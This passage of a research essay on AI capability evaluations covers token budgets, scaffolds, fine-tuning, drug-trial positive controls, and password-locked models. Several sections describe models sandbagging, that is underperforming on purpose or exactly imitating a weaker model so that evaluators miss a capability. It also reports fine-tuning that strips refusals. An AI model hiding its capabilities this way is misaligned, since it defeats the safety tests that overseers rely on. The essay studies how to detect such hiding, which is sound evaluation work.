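Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because they regard a failed test as weak evidence of inability. They point to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a skill from material in its prompt without further training. A model might narrowly fail each part of a dangerous task when testers check the parts separately, but then learn enough from a manual, a few examples or its own earlier mistakes to complete the whole task.

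Even the lower bound needs care when applied outside the test. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard security examination, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. But a real network is not a sample from that set, and the model may do much better there because it can try approaches that the examination did not allow.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the idea of a lower bound into a statistical model. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale, from mild to severe. They assume no false positives, so a test for a capability above the AI system's true level is always negative. A test at or below that level detects the capability with probability r(y), its sensitivity, which can vary along the scale. The estimate of danger is the most severe level that any test detects, so it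 can be too low but never too high.

The probability of missing a system that has crossed a danger threshold y* and reached level y is then

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a modest, constant sensitivity, testers have slightly less than a 10% chance of still not having detected that the system crossed the threshold when it reaches level 10. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold is also set above that level, the chance exceeds 80%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the chance of a miss depends on where testers have put their effort as well as how much they have made.

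In the same model, if sensitivity stays constant at r, the estimate settles about 1/r below the true level. A test programme could therefore be consistent from year to year and still always report a level that is too low.

The model may overstate how likely testers are to detect a danger. In the model, tests at different levels each add to the chance of detection, so a long series of mediocre tests eventually finds the danger. But if all the tests use the same poor scaffold, they may all miss it. Bova and colleagues also looked at evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and found it hard to infer test sensitivities from them. Their r(y) is thus unknown for much the same reason as s.

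Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that better elicitation would not always reveal a capability that a model is hiding. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and perhaps more, can group inputs as a weaker model would and answer accordingly. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator who looks only at the answers can distinguish it from the weaker model. The weaker model cannot imitate the stronger one in the same way, because it cannot respond to a difference between inputs that it cannot detect. Behaviour can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but an evaluator can conclude that the model lacks one only by assuming that it is cooperating.

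The proof shows that a model could do this, but doesn't estimate how often models do. It also assumes that the model can work out the right imitation, which Mahran acknowledges is a further ability that his theory does not represent. Exactly imitating a weaker model over thousands of varied tasks may be very hard. Still, the result shows that any value of s, the detection probability, depends on an assumption about whether the model tries its best. If s is measured on models that do, it will be too high for a model that doesn't.

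### Is a negative result worthless?

By the Bayesian formula, a negative result is uninformative only when s is zero (or when false alarms are as common as true ones), so these arguments don't show that failed attempts are uninformative in general. At s = 0.9, a negative result cuts the odds that the capability is present to a tenth of what they were.

Negative results can also be strong evidence on narrower questions. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 fixed prompts and two possible rates of harmful answers, 1% and 0.5%. If none of the 520 answers is harmful, the odds of the lower rate over the higher one increase by a factor of almost 14. This is useful evidence about how the model responds to such prompts, but it puts no limit on the rate of harmful answers to very different ones.

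Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* even defines a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular setting. For misuse by people, the limit holds if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. In the article's example, 100 full-time contractors test a model in place of lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so the terrorists probably cannot elicit anything the contractors cannot.

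This position is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's than the definitions suggest. They also accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if testers outperform attackers, and they note that testers may have advantages, such as being able to fine-tune the model. But they doubt that current tests meet this condition, and they point out that the advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Redwood Research concedes that 100 contractors could not stand in for everyone who works on an openly available model over many years. So a negative result may establish an upper limit on what a named group can do with a model under fixed conditions, even when it cannot establish one for everyone who might use the model.

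A model's design is sometimes enough to show, without a test, that it lacks a capability, but few dangerous capabilities can be ruled out this easily. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model. Its architecture and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio, whatever the prompt.

### Failure on easier tasks

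A more widely useful argument relies on failures at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. Suppose the model in the network exercise can't list the files in a folder or find a password stored in plain text. A new scaffold might get it past one obstacle, but seems unlikely to enable it to break into a company. The failures are informative because, if the model were capable of the full attack, even a mediocre method should bring out such simple skills.

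The same formula applies when testers try to elicit the simple steps of an attack, but the detection probability is higher. Suppose their method has a 40% chance of bringing out the full attack in a capable model, but a 95% chance of bringing out at least one of its simple steps. If the prior probability that the model is capable is 30%, failure on the full attack alone lowers it to 20%, while failure on every simple step lowers it to about 2%. The testers only need a method that is good enough for the simple steps, even if it isn't the best one.

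Testers often have to use easier tasks anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Testers can instead check whether the model helps people answer multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence concludes that a model that fails such tests is probably safe, while one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. This seems to contradict the lower-bound argument.

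Both views can be true because they concern different inferences. If a model succeeds at the task testers set, it can do that task, but if it fails, it may still be able to. Testers may also use an easy task to judge whether a model can do a much harder one. Success on the easy task is then weak evidence, because the hard task has many other requirements. Failure can be strong evidence that the model can't do the hard task, provided the hard task requires the easy one.

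That condition may not hold. Models can have uneven abilities, and Redwood Research notes that they may do better with strategies that differ from people's. A model that cannot solve a step in the way testers expect might find a way around it. The same fault in the test setup can also affect both the easy tasks and the hard one. If the scaffold cuts off every long output, a capable model may fail them all and look generally weak. A model that hides its abilities could also fail easy tasks on purpose.

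Barnett and Thiergart's point about in-context learning is most persuasive for a model that nearly passes the component tasks, since a small improvement in each might let it complete the attack, and much less persuasive for one that fails them badly. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify claiming that an AI system is safe, therefore recommends that they demonstrate a large margin of safety. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is generally hard to rule out that later improvements in scaffolding will make an AI system dangerous.

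The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes a similar view of arguments that a system is incapable of serious harm. It considers them good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold for concern. These arguments are therefore most convincing for weak models, which worry people least. As models improve and pass the easy tests, developers have to rely on the models' failures at harder tasks, where a better elicitation method could more easily have changed the result.

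## How far do AI test results move when testers try harder?

The invented network exercise assumed that a tenfold larger token budget would raise a model's success rate from zero to 30%. Researchers have run the same models on the same tasks with different amounts of effort to measure how much real results change. Some scores barely change, but in other cases the length of task a model can complete grows about sevenfold.

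The broadest measurement comes from a paper by the AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. TerminalBench tests work done by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. FrontierMath consists of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many subjects. HealthBench consists of medical conversations, which a second model grades against criteria that doctors wrote. The paper also uses AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyber tasks, which bring the total to 12 models, though no benchmark covers all of them.

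The team gave the models three kinds of help:

- **More tokens.** Each attempt at the five main benchmarks could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, and the cyber tasks allowed up to 100 million.
- **Context compaction.** A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so when an attempt grew too long, the model's own summary replaced the earlier parts.
- **Repeated submission.** A model could submit up to 999 answers to one task, unless another model judged that it was just repeating itself.

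On the main benchmarks, each model tried each task ten times. In five runs, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Every run used the same simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues did not tailor their methods to particular benchmarks, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what simple extra effort can bring out.

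### Larger token budgets

The table compares scores at the budgets that published tests typically use with scores at the larger budgets in this study. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the top of the range as the baseline. Gains are averages over the six models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in this study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
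| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues give margins of ±11 points for the first and ±10 for the second. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain there is between one and two problems.

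The gains in software are small because testers already allow large budgets. The SWE-Bench Pro comparison slightly less than doubles the budget, while the HealthBench comparison multiplies it by more than 600. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget started lower and went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. So a software test capped at 1 million tokens could miss a good deal of capability, while one capped at 16 million would probably miss little that this scaffold could bring out.

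McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the token budget ran out. They counted a score as flat if, at that point, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. None of the six models' scores were flat at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, while all six were flat within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

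Newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, mainly because they solve tasks that older models could not solve at all and are more consistent from one run to the next. They also need fewer tokens per solved task, though only on some benchmarks. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's, and testers who use it can underestimate how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's estimate of progress in cyber tasks was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

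### Cyber tasks

The evidence for hidden capability is strongest in cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on 71 of AISI's "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to solve a security puzzle to find a secret piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those as tasks the models couldn't solve. The 8% is a share of tasks, not the rise in every model's score or the chance that a test at 10 million tokens misses a dangerous model.

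AISI also measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the best models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These figures come from a curve fitted to results on many tasks, and they apply only to AISI's narrow cyber exercises, not to every job that would take a person that long.

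A third figure comes from The Last Ones, a much longer task in which an attack on a simulated company network takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model that AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens, much as the invented attack needed at least 500,000. But the 30 million figure comes from one simulated network and a particular set of models, and a more efficient model might need less.

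In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and they saw no plateau. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps in the company network.

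The results also depended heavily on the model. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. In the industrial system, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps. UK AISI later reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. Because these successes came from newer models, they don't show that the earlier tests missed an ability to finish in the older ones.

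With these later data, McFadyen and colleagues did find two curves that levelled off for the company network. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they had for this task, probably levelled off because it could get no further. Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. Only a plateau like Sonnet 4.5's is evidence that a model lacks the capability.

### How much of this is skill?

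Folkerts and colleagues note that the gain from using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, who only had to let it continue and pay for the extra computing. This weakens the claim that dangerous capabilities appear only when a skilled tester brings them out, because spending more is part of elicitation.

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Testers pay more in total when they have to cover many models and kinds of task, but the cost of a single attempt would deter few attackers.

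Too little spending is easier to deal with than missing skill, because testers can double a budget and see whether the score changes, but they cannot list the scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet. The option to spend more makes an AI test more like a drug trial, where a company can pay for more patients.

Each further improvement costs more than the last. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds five points, the gain from 10 million to 20 million tokens takes an extra 10 million tokens, while the same gain from 80 million to 160 million takes an extra 80 million. Testers may therefore run out of money while the score is still rising.

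Using more tokens also takes some skill, because someone had to write the software that compacts the model's context. Without it, a model would run out of room long before it had used 50 million tokens. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution to the improvement from the model's. But once one person has written such software, people with less skill can use it.

### More answers, and knowing which are right

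Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The gain from first answer to best result ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Extra answers use extra tokens, so these gains overlap with those from larger token budgets, and adding the two would count some of the improvement twice.

Feedback on whether an answer was right can make a large difference to a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was smaller (16 points with feedback and 13 without), and on the other three benchmarks McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

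Whether testers should provide such feedback depends on the situation they want to imitate. A model trying to break into a computer system often gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, but someone who asks a model an expert question may have no way to check the reply. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

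The team also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was 3 to 6 points, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who uses only one of these methods could therefore underestimate a model, even with a large token budget.

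Part of the gain on HealthBench may be noise, because the model that graded the answers was unreliable. McFadyen and colleagues compared its grades with those of two stronger models, on answers where the stronger two agreed. Its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, but it was about as likely to grade too high as too low. Only the best of several attempts counts, so the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that one is graded too high by luck. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, but that would be true of an average, not of the best of several grades. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the gain there is much more likely to be real.

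### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

A larger budget gives a model more time to work, while a better scaffold or further training changes how it works. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold and left the models unchanged, so they did not test the effect of a better scaffold or further training.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these other kinds of effort. It compares very different improvements, such as giving a model a web browser or telling it to reason step by step, by their *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing C, and an improvement then raises its score on some benchmark. If a model without the improvement would have needed an amount C′ of training computing to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

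Most of the improvements in the review had a gain of more than 5, and several were above 20. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small model, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then outscored GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computing. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as Toolformer's original training, and for most of the methods in the review the figure was below 1%.

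Davidson and colleagues did not run their own experiments, and they say they have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Some of the scaffolds also improved results partly by using more computing. One that organised a model's work on programming problems had a gain above 10, but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers train many current models to reason at length before answering, which was one of the add-ons in the review. A tester cannot assume that the same add-on would help such a model as much again.

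Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, studied how much someone could improve a cyber agent with very little money and no help from a stronger model. They tested an openly available model with 32 billion parameters on 36 security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. At first, it solved 58% of them in a single attempt. Using eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, which cost less than $36, they raised its success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%.

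The 58% is for one attempt, while the best result allowed several, with the model revising its own instructions after each failure. Some of the improvement therefore came from the extra attempts, but revising the instructions worked better than simply trying again.

Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other puzzles from the same competition, and it then did consistently better on the test puzzles. When they trained it for twice as long, its answers became less varied, and it solved fewer puzzles when it had many attempts. In a separate test, they let the model redesign the sequence of steps in its scaffold, which also raised the success rate, though results varied a lot between versions. Both methods needed more computing in advance than revising the instructions did. They matter more when an attacker gets only one attempt.

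OpenAI staff studied fine-tuning on a larger scale before the company released its open model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. The results for biology were very different from those for cybersecurity.

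In biology, the model improved substantially on many tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. After training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Even after the extra training, the model fell short of experts on some tests, including one on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, a skill for which the team had built specific training data.

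In cybersecurity, the score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The team then tried several other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. In five simulated networks, the model completed nothing without hints before or after the training.

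Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons why cybersecurity improved so little. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had also trained it extensively in this kind of work before the study.

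Other testers might still get better results from the model. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small sets of training examples, and they acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full capability. They were also assessing their own employer's product, and their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

The studies by Wei and by Wallace suggest that spending is a poor guide to how far a score will move. Less than $36 made a large difference to a model with an ordinary scaffold and easy puzzles, while a much more ambitious effort hardly changed the cyber scores of a model that OpenAI had already trained heavily. Extra effort seems to matter when it removes the particular obstacle holding the model back. In biology, that obstacle was largely the model's refusal to answer, which fine-tuning removed.

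### Where extra effort adds little

HealthBench is the clearest case of a score that does not improve with longer attempts. Wallace and colleagues found something similar in biology. They had many copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer, but adding more copies did not improve the results.

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. This fits most of the results. If a model doesn't know a fact and can't look it up, it may gain nothing by thinking for longer. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because models' scores kept rising far past the usual budget even though they had no tools or feedback. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the flat curves on HealthBench reflect missing knowledge, the grading or an unsuitable scaffold.

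Even where extra tokens help, they may not help indefinitely. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared scores and token use for models released in successive half-years. In every period, gains shrank as token use rose, and scores eventually levelled off, generally at higher budgets in later periods. He calls part of his analysis naive. His results may differ from those of the cyber studies that found no plateau because he mostly examined tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and because he compared different models at different budgets, whereas the AISI studies followed the same model as its budget grew.

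Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that longer tasks take more tokens simply because they involve more work. A person who needs a week to write a program is not hiding an ability when they fail to finish it in an hour, and the same may be true of a model that runs out of tokens.

AISI's data largely support this explanation. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. Tasks that took people longer also took models more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, although individual tasks varied widely.

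AISI estimates that with 20 times as many tokens, the best models can do tasks of 14 hours instead of 2, a sevenfold increase. If longer tasks needed more tokens only because they involve more work, the increase should be about twentyfold. Redwood Research expects that, beyond a certain length, each further gain will take disproportionately more computing. Its example of poor but still useful returns is a doubling of task length for every eightfold increase in computing, which would make tasks about 2.7 times as long with a budget 20 times as large. AISI's sevenfold increase lies between these two figures, but the comparison is rough because Redwood Research used invented data for its graphs and a 50% success rate instead of 80%.

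The reason a model needs extra tokens makes little difference to the danger of misuse, because an attacker who can pay for 50 million tokens can use whatever the model achieves with them. But the reason does affect how surprising a failed test should be. If a task would take an expert 20 hours, testers can predict that a token budget suited to one-hour tasks will be too small.

### What a low score means in different subjects

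A low cybersecurity score is weak evidence of inability if the model had only a few million tokens, because recent models may fail tasks at that budget that they could complete for a few dollars more. The score is better evidence if testers raised the budget to tens of millions of tokens and the model stopped making progress early in the task, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. The gpt-oss result is also stronger evidence than an ordinary failure, because the team tried several methods and none helped much.

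In software engineering, a low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test allows 1 million tokens, and fairly good evidence when it allows 16 million, though a better scaffold might still help. In mathematics and on expert questions, a model that scores poorly at the usual budget might gain 10 points or more with a larger one, and perhaps more if it can find out which of its answers are wrong. That could change the verdict on a model close to a threshold, but probably not on one that fails almost everything.

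A low HealthBench score is unlikely to rise just because the model gets more time. It might rise if the model makes several separate attempts, but a user would need a way to recognise the best answer. HealthBench tests medical advice, so its flat curves are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone cause harm with biology.

In biology, testers should first check whether the model refused. If it did, the score doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who can remove the refusals. If the model answered willingly and still failed after targeted training, as gpt-oss did on laboratory protocols, the failure is much better evidence that it lacks the capability. McFadyen and colleagues did not include a biology benchmark, so the large effects of budget in cyber tasks may not apply to biology.

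Readers often lack the information to make these distinctions. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

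## How can testers show that they would have found the capability?

To estimate a test's detection probability, s, testers have to try their methods on models that they know have the capability. Since 2005, drug researchers have done something similar when testing for one particular side effect. They give some volunteers a drug known to cause it and check that the study detects the effect. This drug is a *positive control*, a case included to show that a test can detect what it is meant to detect.

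### The heart-rhythm study

Some drugs slow the heart muscle's electrical recovery after each beat. This appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer *QT interval*, the time from the start of the heart's electrical discharge to the end of its recovery. If the interval becomes much longer, the patient may develop torsade de pointes, an abnormal rhythm that can cause sudden death. Several drugs have been withdrawn from the market because of it.

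The ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted a guideline on the problem, which the FDA published in the United States as *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005). It recommends that most new drugs go through a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) reported that this study had rapidly become a standard part of drug development. According to *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015), it usually compares the new drug at its normal dose, the new drug at a higher dose, a placebo, and a positive control. The positive control is nearly always moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval.

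The FDA becomes concerned when a drug lengthens the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds on average, because drugs with a smaller effect do not appear to cause torsade de pointes. Researchers compare the drug with placebo at each time after the dose and take the largest average difference. The study is negative only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 milliseconds, so a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough.

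The FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets two conditions for the moxifloxacin result. The result must show a clear increase, with the lower end of its confidence interval above zero, and it must show that the study could detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. The size and timing of the effect should also be close to what moxifloxacin usually produces. If the effect seems much weaker than usual, the study may be underestimating the new drug's effect too.

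Suppose that a new drug's largest average effect is 2 milliseconds, with an upper limit of 6. If moxifloxacin has its usual effect in the same study, the negative result stands. If moxifloxacin seems to have no effect, there was a fault in the study. Perhaps the technicians misread the traces, or the volunteers did not swallow their capsules. Recruiting more volunteers would have made the estimate more precise without correcting such errors.

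Regulators do not insist on a positive control in every case. The 2005 guideline already let companies leave it out if they justified the decision and showed in some other way that the study was sensitive enough. The current guidance, which ICH revised in August 2026, describes two ways to do without one when researchers analyse how the effect changes with the drug's concentration in the blood:

- They can test concentrations well above the highest that patients are likely to reach, commonly twice as high. The highest likely concentration already allows for patients who clear the drug slowly, for example because of kidney disease.
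- If that is unsafe or impossible, they can test at the highest likely concentration and add laboratory and animal studies that show a low risk.

Without a positive control, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect if the laboratory and animal studies are missing or do not show a low risk. In that case, an upper limit below 10 milliseconds supports only the weaker claim that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds.

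A high dose can replace the positive control because it should have a larger effect, which even a rather insensitive study would probably detect. A token budget is a little like a dose. Testers can raise it well beyond what a misuser could afford, and if the model still fails, it is less likely to succeed on the misuser's budget. Prompts and scaffolds can't be increased in this way, so testers need something closer to a positive control like moxifloxacin to check whether theirs are good enough.

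### Hiding a capability on purpose

The AI counterpart is to hide a capability in a model and see whether testers can recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Anyone without the password then saw only poor answers, but the researchers could enter it to confirm that the model still had the ability.

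They then tried to recover the ability without the password on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and explaining mistakes in code. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the results are now useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a page of code. When the task was to explain mistakes, the models improved quickly but never did as well as they had with the password.

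The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's often wrong answers as examples, the locked models outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for tests of the most capable models, because there may be no human or machine that can supply good examples of the task. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

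Testers who have no good examples may still be able to recognise a correct answer. They can let the model try many times and train it on its successes, a form of reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but did much worse in mathematics. The locked model in mathematics was imitating a very weak model, so it rarely found a correct answer and had few successes to learn from.

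In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to reach by adding a technique called circuit breaking. This changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers when the password is absent, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same kind of model. Hofstätter and colleagues tested the models on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction.

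On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability even from the circuit-broken models. Useful methods included showing the model solved examples and writing the first words of its reply. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it answers, did not work. On the programming tasks, prompting failed on the circuit-broken models, and only further training recovered the ability. Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests, was one kind that worked.

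Testers who had checked their prompts only on the multiple-choice questions would therefore have trusted those prompts too much in programming. A positive control has to resemble the capability testers are looking for. Regulators have the same concern about a control drug with too large an effect on the QT interval, because detecting a large effect does not show that a study could detect one of 5 milliseconds. The FDA suggests looking at the hours when the control drug's effect is smaller. AI testers could likewise include planted capabilities that are hard to recover as well as easy ones.

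### When the testers do not know which models are hiding something

Researchers who know that a model has a hidden ability may keep trying until they find it, whereas testers of an ordinary model have to decide when to give up. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed the advantage of knowing in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to say which were underperforming and on which tasks, without knowing how the models had been trained. Two models had password-locked abilities. The other three were decoys, which could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that did not affect their scores.

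The red team had to prove that each locked model had a hidden capability. The model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the password could not contain any hint about how to solve the task. A decoy could score no more than 5 points below the model the red team made it from.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the locked models and mistaking all three decoys for locked ones. It then had 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers per task. Training helped the team identify the locked model it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

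The decoys served the same purpose as a placebo. In the first phase, the blue team accused half of the locked models but also every decoy, so an accusation was no evidence that a model was hiding anything. Without the decoys, the accusations of locked models would have looked like successful detections.

For a safety test, recovering a capability matters more than deciding why the model failed to show it, and the results for recovery were much better. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the task restored the full performance of both locked models, but training on other tasks, where the models were not underperforming, did not. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on one kind of problem could unlock others that the password also covered, but training on problems it didn't cover did little. Testers should therefore train a model on the dangerous task itself,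 or something very close to it, if they can.

Anti-refusal training worked in *The Elicitation Game* but did not work here. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of hiding the ability, so the recovery rate depends on more than the elicitation method.

### What a recovery rate is worth

Suppose a testing team takes ten models, each with a planted ability to attack simulated networks, and recovers the ability in nine. Its best estimate of s is 0.9. If the probability that a new model has the ability was 30% before testing, a negative result from this team lowers it to about 4%.

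But ten models is a small sample. For nine successes out of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval is 56% to 99.7%. If the detection probability were 56%, the new model would still have a 16% chance of having the ability. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

| Planted abilities recovered | 95% interval for s | Chance that the new model has the ability after a negative result |
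|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% | 0% to 27% |
| 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% | 0.1% to 16% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 0% to 12% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | 2% to 7% |

The first row applies to Taylor and colleagues, whose perfect result with fine-tuning came from two locked models. They say they had too few models to offer any statistical guarantee. Even a perfect record on ten models is consistent with a method that misses almost a third of hidden capabilities. By the rule of three, a team would need to recover about 60 planted abilities without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%.

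These calculations treat the planted models as independent, so the true interval will be wider if the researchers make all ten from the same original model and hide the ability in the same way. They should also decide beforehand what counts as a recovery. The models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained to explain mistakes in code improved greatly but did not regain their full ability, so whether they count as recoveries depends on how much improvement the rule requires.

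### Are planted capabilities easier to find than natural ones?

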